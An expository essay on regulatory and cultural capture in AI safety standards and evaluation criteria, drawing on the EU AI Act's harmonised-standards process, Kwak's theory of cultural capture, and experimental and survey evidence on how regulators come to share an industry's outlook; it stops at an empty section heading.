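# Cultural capture in AI safety standards and evaluation criteria

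## Capture, standards and safety tests: the background

Regulatory capture is a process by which an industry repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Scholars first described it in the agencies that oversaw railways, airlines and broadcasting. In artificial intelligence, much of the rule-writing happens outside such agencies, in committees that draft technical standards and in the companies and institutes that devise safety tests. Developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, take part in both. They know the technology well and have a great deal to gain or lose from where pass marks are set.

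People who allege capture can mean either material or cultural capture. Material capture works through money, jobs, budgets or political pressure. Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and relationships, and it leaves officials sincerely holding the industry's view. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes these channels for bank regulators. Unlike an official who knowingly goes easy on a company because she hopes to work there, an official who has absorbed the company's idea of a good test does not realize she is favoring it, and her bias will not show up on a conflict-of-interest form.

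### What counts as capture

Kwak takes his definition from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the book in which his chapter appeared. For capture to exist, regulation must move "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, and the movement must come from "the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture therefore has a good deal to show:

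- an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that others could prove it wrong
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

The public interest is the hardest of these to identify. Kwak discusses the American agencies that loosened bank rules before the financial crisis of 2007. The results were terrible, but a reasonable policy can turn out badly, and regulators had plausible arguments at the time that freer markets would make credit cheaper. Kwak thinks some of the decisions were still indefensible, but he doesn't think one can say that of all of them.

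An industry's support for a rule does not prove capture either. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter give the example of the Federal Radio Commission, which in 1927 refused to widen the band of frequencies open to American broadcasters. Later writers saw the decision as a favour to existing stations because it protected them from competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the historical record and found essentially no evidence of capture. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the decision.

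The suspicion that regulators come to think like the industry they regulate is older than the phrase "cultural capture". In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. He wrote that the older such a body got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only a prediction by one observer with a stake in the matter.

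Their definition requires intent on the industry's part, so an official who sincerely thinks like a developer can still count as captured, provided that developers did something to bring this about. But if officials and developers think alike simply because they studied the same subject in the same departments, there would be no capture under this definition, even though the rules might be just as lopsided. The usual remedies, such as restricting lobbying, would not address the problem because there would be no lobbying to restrict.

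Capture also varies in degree. Under weak capture, regulation does less good than it could, but the public is still better off with it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a wholly new policy and agency. Moss and Carpenter express this distinction in terms of a regulation's benefits B, its costs K, the loss due to capture C, and the smallest net benefit η that would make the regulation worth having. Without capture, the regulation is worth having if B − K ≥ η. Capture is strong when it makes such a regulation no longer worth having, so that B − K − C < η.

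Suppose a testing rule prevents harm worth 100 and costs 30 to run, and η is zero. Without capture, its net benefit is 70. If capture destroys 50 of that, the capture is weak, because a net benefit of 20 remains, even though more than two thirds has been lost. If capture destroys 80, the rule does net harm of 10 and the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and they warn against treating every sign of industry influence as a reason to abolish the rule.

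Safety tests can lead to strong capture in their own way, by giving false assurance. If a test misses the real danger, and buyers and officials relax because a system passed it, they might have been safer if there had been no test and they had stayed suspicious.

### Tests, thresholds and standards

An evaluation is any procedure for finding out what an AI system can do, what it tends to do or what harm it might cause. A team that spends a week trying to coax a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison is carrying out an evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare one system with another. Five hundred multiple-choice questions on laboratory biology, worth one point each, would make a benchmark.

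Someone has to decide which test scores are good enough, which requires a threshold. A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a company may not build or release a system, or must protect it better. For instance, a government might forbid the release of any model that raises the yearly chance of an accident with a thousand deaths by more than one in a million. Such probabilities are very hard to estimate for an AI model. A capability threshold avoids the estimate by using a level of ability instead. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards before release once a model can guide an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus. This is more convenient, but it relies on a judgement about how ability leads to harm.

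A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to build, test or manage a product or process. One example is EN 18286, published in July 2026 by CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers the quality management system of an organisation that provides AI systems. It therefore concerns the organisation's internal procedures more than the behaviour of any particular model.

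### How a test gains force

A hypothetical company sells emergency call centres software that reads a transcript of each call and sorts the calls by urgency. To find out whether it is safe, the engineers collect 1,000 old transcripts and ask doctors to pick out the urgent ones. The doctors pick 200. The software flags 192 of them, or 96 per cent, and the company sets its pass mark at 95 per cent.

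The engineers have already made most of the decisions that matter. They chose to test for missed emergencies and left out other harms, such as slower help for callers who speak the language badly. Their measure is the share of urgent calls flagged, which gives a missed heart attack the same weight as a missed broken hip. Their cut-off allows ten urgent callers in 200 to wait, and it happens to be slightly lower than what the product could already achieve. They also ran the test themselves. A conscientious engineer with a deadline could have made all of these choices.

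Other laboratories then copy the test because it is free and call centres want figures they can compare. Each laboratory could add transcripts from callers who speak the language poorly, but its score would no longer be comparable with the others', so each has a reason to leave the test set unchanged. The first company's choice of which harm to test for and how to measure it is now common practice in the industry, though nobody outside that company ever argued for it.

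Next, a standards committee sets out to write a document on the accuracy of such software. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who long took part in standard-setting. According to him, drafting tends to begin with an empty page and an open call for contributions, and companies send in their internal policies. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," he said. The investigation rests on interviews with just over ten people and comes from a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens.

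In the invented case, the company submits its test and nobody else has a complete text. Members may argue about whether the pass mark should be 97 instead of 95, but they would have to start again to address a different harm or use a different measure. They might also drop the number and only require each company to choose and document its own pass mark. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the European committee on AI standards, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

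Legislators usually prefer not to write a figure for acceptable risk into law. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires that the risk remaining after a company has taken precautions be "acceptable", but the legislators left others to work out what that means. They also decided that companies would assess most high-risk systems themselves.

At the end of the chain, an official sees a score of 96 against a pass mark of 95. She can accept the score or order a new test, which would require money, transcripts and a reason. The pass mark was originally set slightly below one product's score, but it is now supported by a rival industry's practice, a committee's consensus and a statute.

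### Why a committee's text has legal effect

Most technical standards are voluntary, but European law gives some of them unusual weight. Since 1985, EU legislators have limited many product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. This system developed around products such as toys and medical devices, and the AI Act extends it to software that can affect fundamental rights.

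The European Commission described the standards procedure in February 2026, in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first sends a request to the standards organisations. Its request for the AI Act, sent in 2023 and again in amended form in 2025, covers ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and accuracy. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, then writes the drafts. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but do not vote or draft. Outsiders can comment during a public enquiry. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the *Official Journal*, the EU's legal gazette. Member states and the European Parliament may still object after that.

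Citation changes a standard's legal status. Under *Article 40*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a high-risk system or general-purpose model that conforms to a cited standard is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, who have to disprove conformity, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A company may still show in some other way that it complies, but then it has to make the case itself. An authority that suspected the call-sorting software of failing foreign callers would start at a disadvantage against a company with a valid test report.

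The EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. In its 2024 *Public.Resource.Org* judgment, it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The European Commission holds that this applies to a standard only once the Commission has cited it. Drafts, minutes and experts' contributions stay closed, so the public can read the finished standard but cannot see whether a committee member proposed a different measure that was rejected, which someone studying capture would want to know.

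How much the Commission's review can correct is debatable. Officials check whether a standard gives the protection the law demands, whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices, and whether others could reproduce its tests. Beyond that, the Commission considers the technical content the standards organisations' responsibility. A test with a pass mark of 95 per cent is as reproducible as one with a pass mark of 99. A reviewer could object that 95 per cent protects too few callers, but the Act gives no figure to support that objection.

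Still, the review is a real check. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, and turned it down for this purpose because its concept of risk and its overall objective differed fundamentally from the Act's. The committee wrote EN 18286 to fill the gap. According to *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital regulation, EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission had cited it. An amendment postponed the duties it supports to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as Mills reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

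The European Ombudsman closed her inquiry in November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open. She examined the Commission's supervision, not whether different authors would have written different standards.

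### If the industry seats were empty

That separate matter is the question for everything that follows: if every industry seat were removed, would the tests and thresholds come out differently?

If university researchers, health officials and patients' groups had drafted the call-sorting standard instead, they might have counted other harms, set the mark at 99 and sent the software to an outside laboratory. That would mean the committee's membership had shaped the standard, and a rule about who may sit on it would do some good. But the new members might still have chosen a fixed set of transcripts and a single average score, because they had been trained to regard that as a rigorous test. In that case a shared outlook had shaped the standard, and changing the membership would change little unless the new members had been trained differently.

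Real cases are harder to classify. A professor whose laboratory depends on a developer's grants holds no industry seat but still has a material interest. JTC 21 has many members from industry, though the Commission and its critics dispute the proportion. The test might also survive the change of authors because it is a good test. Developers know things about their systems that outsiders do not, and officials who agree with them may have been persuaded by the better argument.

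## Theories of how an industry's outlook reaches its regulators

Economists first explained capture without reference to what regulators believe. In the classic account, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler treated regulation as a product that industries buy. He wrote that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which operates "primarily for its benefit".

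### Regulation as a purchase

An industry can use the state's power to coerce to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hamper substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought most industries would rather have protection from competitors than cash, since new firms would soon arrive to share the cash. In return, the industry gives politicians votes and resources, such as campaign contributions and jobs for party workers. Voters rarely stop this exchange because each of them loses little. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more. He was sure an informed public would vote them down, but few people would find it worthwhile to study oil quotas.

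He tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. For 48 states he estimated the equation

W = a + bF + cH + dR

where W is the heaviest four-wheel truck the state allowed, F the number of farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers, H the average length of a rail haul, and R the percentage of highways with a good surface. Stigler expected b, c and d to be positive. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, railways feared trucks mainly on short routes, and good roads could bear the weight. All three were positive and statistically significant, and together the variables accounted for about half of the variation between states. With weights in thousands of pounds and distances in miles, c was 0.0287. So where rail freight travelled 100 miles further on average, the state tended to allow trucks about 2,900 pounds heavier.

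Stigler took this as a sign that railways had obtained tight limits where trucks threatened their business. But Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report another explanation from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Thinly populated states have longer rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so legislators who cared only about the public might have set much the same limits.

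On this theory, reasoning with regulators achieves little. Stigler thought that criticizing the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railways made as much sense as criticizing a grocery chain for selling groceries. Getting a different commission would require changing its political support and no longer rewarding commissioners for their services to the industry. If he was right, the same should hold for a committee on AI standards. Its members' ideas about good testing would matter little, and the standards would change once their rewards changed.

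Later work in this tradition allowed for more motives. Michael Levine and Jennifer Forrence wrote in 1990 that capture exists when self-interested regulators choose policies that an informed public would not support. In Kwak's summary, the regulators may depend on the industry for their budgets, face pressure from legislators it finances, or hope for better-paid jobs in it. But Levine and Forrence also accepted that the general interest sometimes wins, and that regulators sometimes have enough freedom to act on their convictions, which leaves open where those convictions come from.

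### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak is concerned with influence that depends on who is speaking, and he describes three ways it works. He does not object to companies trying to convince regulators with argument and evidence.

One theory is that an industry's outlook spreads through identity. People tend to trust those they see as their own kind, so a regulator who feels closer to bankers than to their customers will more readily believe the bankers. How she sees her job also matters. Kwak gives the example of a dispute over whether credit card late fees count as interest. If they do, banks are free from many state limits on them. One argument for counting them as interest is that it makes credit cheaper. An official who sees herself as a steward of efficient markets will be more open to that argument than one who sees herself as the defender of ordinary people against large corporations,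 even though both want ordinary people to be better off.

Kwak describes how staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank in 2010. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but actually worked for the federal agency that supervised the bank.

Status is a separate influence, because people also defer to and imitate those they admire but don't resemble. This deference is sometimes sensible, as when a layperson defers to someone with a relevant degree. But people also defer to those they admire on matters where the admired person has no special knowledge, and admiration has the most influence when people find it hard to learn the truth for themselves. Before the financial crisis, bankers had wealth and glamour, and Nobel laureates were associated with the theories behind modern finance. An official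 who adopted those theories could feel that she belonged among sophisticated people.

Relationships matter because people care about the opinions of those they meet regularly. Kwak's best illustration is the reverse of capture, with government officials influencing a visitor. In 2009 the blogger Steve Randy Waldman left a meeting at the US Treasury more sympathetic to the officials than when he arrived, and he wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little". Kwak attended a similar meeting a few months later, where guests received no material benefit except cookies.

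Such pressure could in principle favour consumer groups as much as banks, but banks can afford to keep meeting regulators. In 2011 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US derivatives regulator, said his agency had held 475 meetings in five months, probably more than 90 per cent of them with large institutions or corporations.

Each mechanism can operate alone. A civil servant who distrusts banks on principle may still be influenced by a bank lawyer she sees every week at the school gate. Kwak supports all three mechanisms with laboratory experiments, but he does not claim that friendship or admiration could persuade a regulator to adopt an absurd policy. The industry still needs a plausible argument, which social pressures make easier for the regulator to accept and harder to give up.

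### When the pull should be strongest

Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most under these conditions:

- regulators and industry representatives are similar people
- the industry has a purpose that regulators can share
- it enjoys high social or intellectual status
- many social ties connect the two sides
- the issues are technically complex, and it is unclear who would gain from each policy

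In an interview with ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Kwak applied some of this to technology companies. He said that people see technology, unlike coal mining, as the future, and that outsiders find it hard to judge. He also said that technology companies often face strong opponents. For example, telecom companies fought them when they wanted rules requiring equal treatment of internet traffic. It is less obvious which rich industry would oppose AI companies in a dispute over how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

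Officials' sense of purpose could make cultural capture in AI either less or more likely. Kwak thinks the US Environmental Protection Agency resists the industries it regulates partly because people join it to protect the environment. People may likewise join a government AI safety institute to prevent harm, which could make them just as independent. But leading developers profess the same purpose, and an official who believes them may come to see their safety teams as colleagues.

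Kwak acknowledges that several of the conditions also make material capture easier. Similar people with many social ties can do each other favours and find each other jobs. Finding all five conditions in AI governance would therefore be a reason to look for cultural capture, but would not show that it had happened.

Kwak also suggests that the two kinds of capture can substitute for each other. Bribes would be the simplest and surest method if they were legal. As the law or public scrutiny makes bribes and similar inducements harder to use, an industry has more reason to rely on prestige and social contact. The substitution may also work in reverse. Kwak told ProMarket that finance lost much of its prestige in the crisis and went back to buying political support. He has no measurements of either kind of influence before and after the crisis, so this is an observer's impression.

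Cultural capture can assist material capture as well as replace it. Kwak draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people adjust their beliefs to fit their actions. A regulator who believes that banks harm their customers will feel uneasy about siding with a bank. If she comes to believe that free markets are good for ordinary people, she can side with it comfortably, and her career may benefit. Her belief is sincere, but she might not have adopted it if it had hurt her career prospects. An evaluator of AI models who hopes to work for a developer could come to admire that developer's tests in the same way, so sincerity alone cannot rule out a material motive.

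It is unclear whether cultural capture has to be intentional. In his chapter, Kwak describes it as a strategy open to interest groups, but he told ProMarket that it was to some extent a side effect of how business is done. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, only the deliberate version can be capture, and Kwak accepts that what he describes does not always meet that definition. Intent matters more for deciding whether developers are to blame than for predicting whether a committee without them would write a different test.

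### Other accounts of shared thinking

Before Kwak, the economist Willem Buiter argued that the US Federal Reserve had absorbed the outlook of the industry it regulated. He made the charge in August 2008 at the central bankers' annual meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The blog post *Buiter on the central banks* (2008) quotes his definition of "cognitive regulatory capture" as officials "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of those they supervise. Kwak suggests that identity, status and relationships might explain this osmosis. According to macroblog's *Deep questions from Jackson Hole* (2008), the economist Alan Blinder immediately answered Buiter's paper with an equally forthright defence of the Fed.

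In *The Situation* (2003), Hanson and Yosifon used social psychology to describe "deep capture", in which powerful interests shape how a whole society thinks, including its officials. For example, people readily blame a bad outcome on the choices of the person who suffers it, and companies gain by encouraging this habit because it makes regulation seem unnecessary. If deep capture has occurred, replacing a committee's industry members with ordinary citizens will achieve less than one might hope, because the citizens have absorbed the same assumptions. The theory is also very hard to test, since researchers would struggle to find anyone unaffected for comparison.

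Information capture can happen even when regulators don't share the industry's beliefs. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described in 2010 how American agencies must consider every submission they receive, which allows companies to overwhelm them with technical detail. An official who dislikes a company may still have no time to check its figures. Kwak points out that overloaded people look for shortcuts, such as trusting a familiar or impressive person, so overloading officials with information can also strengthen cultural capture. This matters for AI standards because a developer can supply information without a seat on the committee, and could even leave the committee and still send it the only complete draft.

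In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognized knowledge of a subject who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. He saw their shared expertise as a resource for governments, which turn to them for advice when uncertain. Haas had studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, where scientists with a common understanding of pollution helped governments that distrusted one another agree on controls.

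Similar training, close ties and a complex subject are among Kwak's warning signs, but they also make an epistemic community useful. Haas distinguished such a community from an interest group by how its members would respond to findings that undermined their beliefs about cause and effect. He expected them to withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. That standard is demanding, and in a young field such as AI evaluation, it may be hard to say which findings should make the experts withdraw.

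There is also a case for tolerating some capture. *Regulatory capture and quality* formally models an industry that can spend resources on influence, with some of that spending also producing information that improves the rules. The paper concludes that making a regulator immune to influence is not generally the best policy, because an industry has more reason to produce information when it can hope to sway the regulator. Kwak also grants that close relationships can help people share what they know. A testing institute that kept developers at a distance might be more independent but know less about their models.

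### Persuaded or captured?

Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, complains that non-material capture, on closer examination, begins to resemble "the marketplace of ideas", in which some ideas win and others do not. For example, one official might agree with a developer after carefully checking its evidence, while a colleague agrees because he admires its engineers. Both are sincere, neither took any money, and their votes and stated reasons may be identical.

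Engstrom, a law professor, thinks solid evidence is also hard to find for the older theory, material capture, since large and scattered groups often do well in politics and concentrated interests often lose. Carpenter (2014) similarly finds in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that many studies show regulators' decisions matching an industry's wishes, but few can show that this is capture. The regulator may have been representing legitimate interests, or the industry and the public may have wanted the same thing.

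Accusations of capture are also weak evidence that it has occurred. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rule-making at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups tended to call a process captured when they had not got the outcome they wanted.

Researchers can avoid guessing at motives by comparing a rule with the law behind it. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that statutes could serve as a measure of the public interest, and that capture occurs when special interests have pulled policy away from what the legislature intended. This works best where the statute is specific, but the AI Act requires "acceptable" risk, which a very wide range of pass marks could arguably satisfy. Even a clear departure from the law would not show whether money or a shared outlook had caused it.

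Kwak acknowledged from the start that cultural capture is hard to prove. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, a blog post about his chapter, he said the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology". In the chapter, he wrote that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) went on to "completely concede the identification problem", meaning that different causes would leave the same evidence. He wrote that regulatory decisions have too many possible causes, and that it is hard to find out how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

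Kwak still thought the cause was sometimes obvious, as in a case that followed the financial crisis. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, investigated the bank Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment. James Kidney, a commission lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives, but his colleagues opposed this. In an email, the head of the investigating team described defendants in such cases as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak read this as sympathy for people the lawyers saw as like themselves.

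The email is better evidence than a vote would be, because it records a reason unrelated to the strength of the case. It still isn't proof, since prosecutors may properly consider whether an offence was out of character, and Kwak says he cannot judge whether the agency would have won the broader case. It would help to know whether the same lawyers were as forgiving towards defendants from humbler backgrounds.

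Kwak's theory still holds after his concession, but only as a claim about patterns across many decisions. A single decision cannot show whether an official was culturally captured or honestly persuaded. Over many decisions, officials who judge arguments on their merits should respond to contrary evidence, largely regardless of whether a developer or a critic presents it. If identity, status or friendship sways them, the speaker should matter more and the evidence less. The distinction is imperfect, because it is reasonable to give extra weight to someone who has often been right.

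### Four tests

These differences suggest four questions to ask about any body that writes AI standards or safety tests. The answers depend on what is driving its decisions:

| Test | Seats or material interest | Shared outlook | Honest persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does content stay the same when the seats change? | No | Yes, if the new members have the same training | Yes, if the new members see the same evidence |
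| 2. Do members without industry ties, but with the same training, decide as industry members do? | No | Yes | Yes, and informed people with other training come to agree on the facts |
| 3. Does content follow industry practice where industry is a minority? | No, unless the majority depends on industry in other ways | Yes | Only where the practice is better than the alternatives |
| 4. Does the view persist where no job or money is at stake? | No | Yes, even against good contrary evidence | Yes, until good contrary evidence appears |

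The tests distinguish a shared outlook from influence through committee seats or money better than they distinguish it from honest persuasion. Making the second distinction usually requires knowing how people responded to evidence or to a rival proposal.

One test of whether a standard reflects its committee's outlook is to change the members and see whether the content changes. Ideally, two committees with different members would each draft the standard from scratch. In practice, new members usually inherit a draft and may keep its contents because rewriting would take another year, in which case stable content reflects inertia. The test is also uninformative if the new members depend on industry grants for their income.

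Separating the effect of engineers' training from that of industry ties requires a third group, with different training and no ties. Suppose engineers who work for the makers of the emergency-call software described earlier propose a pass mark of 95 per cent, university engineers with no industry money propose 95.5, and a group of nurses and patients' representatives proposes 99. Industry ties would account for a difference of half a percentage point, while the two groups without ties would differ by 3.5 points. Training is the obvious possible explanation for the larger gap, although nurses may also be stricter because they would have to deal with patients' families.

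Engineers have good reason to agree on questions of fact, such as how to measure the share of urgent calls that the software misses, and other people have good reason to defer to them. But their training gives them no special authority on questions of value, such as how many missed heart attacks are acceptable. If the engineers also agree on that, and nearly everyone else disagrees with them, evidence alone is unlikely to explain the agreement.

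When companies hold a minority of seats on a standards committee, they cannot win by votes alone, so a text that closely follows company practice needs another explanation. Members may share the companies' outlook, but information capture is also a serious possibility. Developers may hold a fifth of the seats and still supply the only usable draft, or pay for most of the hours spent editing it. The committee's records would help distinguish these explanations. If members compared the companies' method with others and gave reasons for preferring it, persuasion is more likely. If nobody proposed an alternative because members lacked the time to write one, that suggests information capture. If they never thought one was needed, a shared outlook is more likely.

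Kwak argues that a regulator who sides with an industry out of self-interest would switch sides for a better offer, but that beliefs held for identity or status are "sticky" and not easily shifted by either a higher offer or a rational argument. Retired officials and academics without industry funding are therefore worth studying, because they have nothing at stake. Retired officials provide weaker evidence, since a belief that once helped a career can outlast it. A better test would be to find people who hold the same view but never stood to gain from it, and see whether they give it up when the evidence turns against it.

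## Experiments, surveys and career data on regulators

Kwak's account of identity and status draws on experiments in which people, usually students, share or trade small sums of money. Other researchers have surveyed financial supervisors, followed their careers and compared how different examiners grade the same bank. Their results support parts of his theory, but the effects are mostly small. The study with the strongest design found large differences between examiners, but attributes them to something other than a shared outlook or the hope of an industry job.

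### Identity and status in the laboratory

Chen and Li (2008), in *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, sorted people into almost meaningless groups. Most of their 562 participants were students at the University of Michigan. In the main version of the experiment, each participant chose a favourite from each of five pairs of paintings, one by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then formed a Klee group and a Kandinsky group. Members chatted online with their own group about who had painted two more pictures, and divided tokens between other participants. Finally, they played two-person games with anonymous partners from either group, for tokens worth one cent each.

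In one game, a player could take 700 tokens and leave her partner 200, or take 600 and leave her partner 600. Sixty-six per cent of players chose the equal split when the partner came from their own group, compared with 38 per cent when the partner came from the other group and 50 per cent in a control condition without groups.

Chen and Li used 24 such games to estimate how much players cared about their partners. They assumed that a player tries to maximise

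U = wP + (1 − w)S

where S is her own payoff, P is her partner's, and w is the weight she puts on the partner's payoff. When the player was ahead, w was 0.47 for a partner from her own group and 0.32 for one from the other group. It was 0.43 for players without groups, so dividing people reduced their concern for outsiders more than it increased their concern for insiders. If the same holds for officials, one who comes to identify with developers may treat them much as before but care less about everyone else.

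The finding closest to law enforcement is that players were 13 percentage points less likely to punish a partner who had behaved badly if the partner came from their own group. But raising the cost of punishment by a dollar reduced it by 32 points, so being in the same group had about the same effect as adding 40 cents to the cost.

Assigning people to groups at random affected their choices as much as grouping them by taste in paintings. The online chat made participants feel about one point more attached to their group on a ten-point scale, but it clearly changed behaviour in only one of the 24 games. In the main version, 39 per cent of participants made choices that depended on their partner's group, and such choices became rarer as the games went on. *Groupy vs. NonGroupy Social Preferences* (2016) examines individuals because people differ in this way, whereas most economic experiments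 with groups estimate only average behaviour.

Chen and Li also review experiments that had different results. Kendra McLeish and Robert Oxoby found that people punished unfair offers from their own group more severely than offers from outsiders. Gary Charness and colleagues found no difference in cooperation between insiders and outsiders until they made the groups more prominent.

As evidence on status, Kwak cites *The Economic Value of Status* (Ball and Eckel, 1998). Ball and Eckel gave participants a trivia quiz and named some of them "stars". Participants believed the quiz had determined who was a star, but the choice was effectively random. They then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Stars received better offers. Kwak concedes that participants may have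 thought good quiz players deserved more money, or would be quicker to refuse a low offer.

A later experiment makes these explanations less likely. In *Status in Markets*, Ball, Eckel and colleagues (2001) awarded high status by quiz score in some sessions and openly at random in others. Participants then traded in a market where supply and demand left a range of possible prices. For example, if every seller will accept 20 and every buyer will pay 80, they can all trade at any price in between. Prices were higher when sellers had the higher status and lower when buyers did. The higher-status side earned more even when everyone knew its status had been assigned at random.

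In the market experiment, status affected the price within a range that economic conditions had left open. A committee choosing a pass mark has similar latitude when the law requires only "acceptable" risk. The experiment gives no reason to think that status would make people accept a price outside that range.

### From students to officials

Researchers can assign people to artificial groups at random, which, as Goette, Huffman and Meier explain, lets them infer that group membership itself caused a difference in behaviour. This is harder to infer with real groups, because bankers and regulators who get on well, for example, may have been alike before they met.

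The experiments are also relevant to the fourth test, whether a view persists where no job or money is at stake. Students couldn't advance their careers by favouring an anonymous admirer of Klee, and some gave up money to do it. Favouritism therefore doesn't need a material motive, at least among students and when the sums are small.

The effect could be larger or smaller among officials. They may have known the people they regulate for years and share a profession with them, which should create a stronger bond than a shared preference for Kandinsky's paintings. But officials also have to give reasons, follow procedures and answer to superiors. Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman found that labelling people as a team was not enough to overcome self-interest, though solving problems together increased cooperation.

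Chen and Li's players also differed from regulators in that they punished people who had harmed them, whereas a regulator judges harm to others. Helen Bernhard and colleagues studied a situation closer to a regulator's in Papua New Guinea, where they let third parties from two native groups punish unfair behaviour. The third parties judged offenders from their own group more leniently, but were also more generous to victims from it. So a regulator's favouritism could help the public if she identified with the people at risk.

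The largest gap between this evidence and Kwak's theory is that the theory concerns which arguments officials accept, while Chen and Li measured how people treat each other's earnings. Some of the other experiments that Kwak cites are more relevant. In one, people trusted members of their own group more. In another, they were more likely to respond to a signal from a high-status partner than from a low-status one. However, nobody in either experiment was asked to judge technical evidence.

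### Supervisors who say "we"

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, measured identification among actual supervisors. They sent an anonymous survey to all staff responsible for financial supervision at De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, and the AFM, which supervises how financial firms conduct their business, and analysed 254 responses. Both authors worked at the central bank, which published the paper.

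Dutch financial supervisors rated six statements about their identification with the financial sector on a scale from 1 to 7. One was "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult", and another concerned whether they say "we" or "they" when talking about the sector. The average score was 3.2, below the midpoint of 4, so the typical supervisor did not identify with the sector. Identification with their own institution, measured on a similar scale, averaged 4.8.

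Regulators who had worked in finance longer identified with it slightly more. An additional 6.4 years in the sector went with a score about 0.18 points higher (a standardised coefficient of 0.18). The time in finance may not have caused this, because people who like bankers may also stay in banking longer.

The evidence for a link with performance is weaker. Because the survey was anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan couldn't obtain ratings from managers, so they asked supervisors how their boss would rate them. Supervisors who identified more with finance expected lower ratings, with a standardised coefficient of −0.17. Each additional point of identification was associated with a rating about 0.12 points lower on the seven-point performance scale. The regression also accounts for how strongly supervisors identify with their own profession and institution. The simple correlation was only −0.05,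 statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The performance questions covered whether supervisors completed their duties, but not whether they were lenient towards banks. If a whole department had absorbed the industry's outlook, a boss might rate its most captured member highly. The survey therefore shows that some supervisors identify with the sector, and that those who used to work in it do so a little more, but not that this changed any decision about a bank.

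Supervisors' identification with their own profession appeared to offset their identification with the finance industry. In Veltrop and de Haan's full model, the coefficient linking identification with finance to performance is −0.20 for supervisors with average professional identification, −0.37 for those one standard deviation below average, and −0.03, close to zero, for those one standard deviation above. Veltrop and de Haan recommend introductory courses and professional associations to strengthen supervisors' sense of their own profession.

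They also argue that making officials wait before they change jobs, or rotating them between posts, would do little, because identification neither fades nor grows with years as a supervisor. But in their own regression, longer service as a supervisor went with slightly more identification with finance (a statistically significant coefficient of 0.14). This could be because supervisors slowly absorb the industry's outlook or because those who dislike the industry leave sooner, which can't be determined from a survey taken at one moment.

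A background in the industry may also make supervisors better at their work. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2023) study bankers who join European supervisory authorities. They consider the overall effect unclear in advance, because former bankers may know better how to enforce the rules but may also favour old colleagues. About half the supervisors at the Dutch authorities came from the financial industry.

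### Jobs before and after

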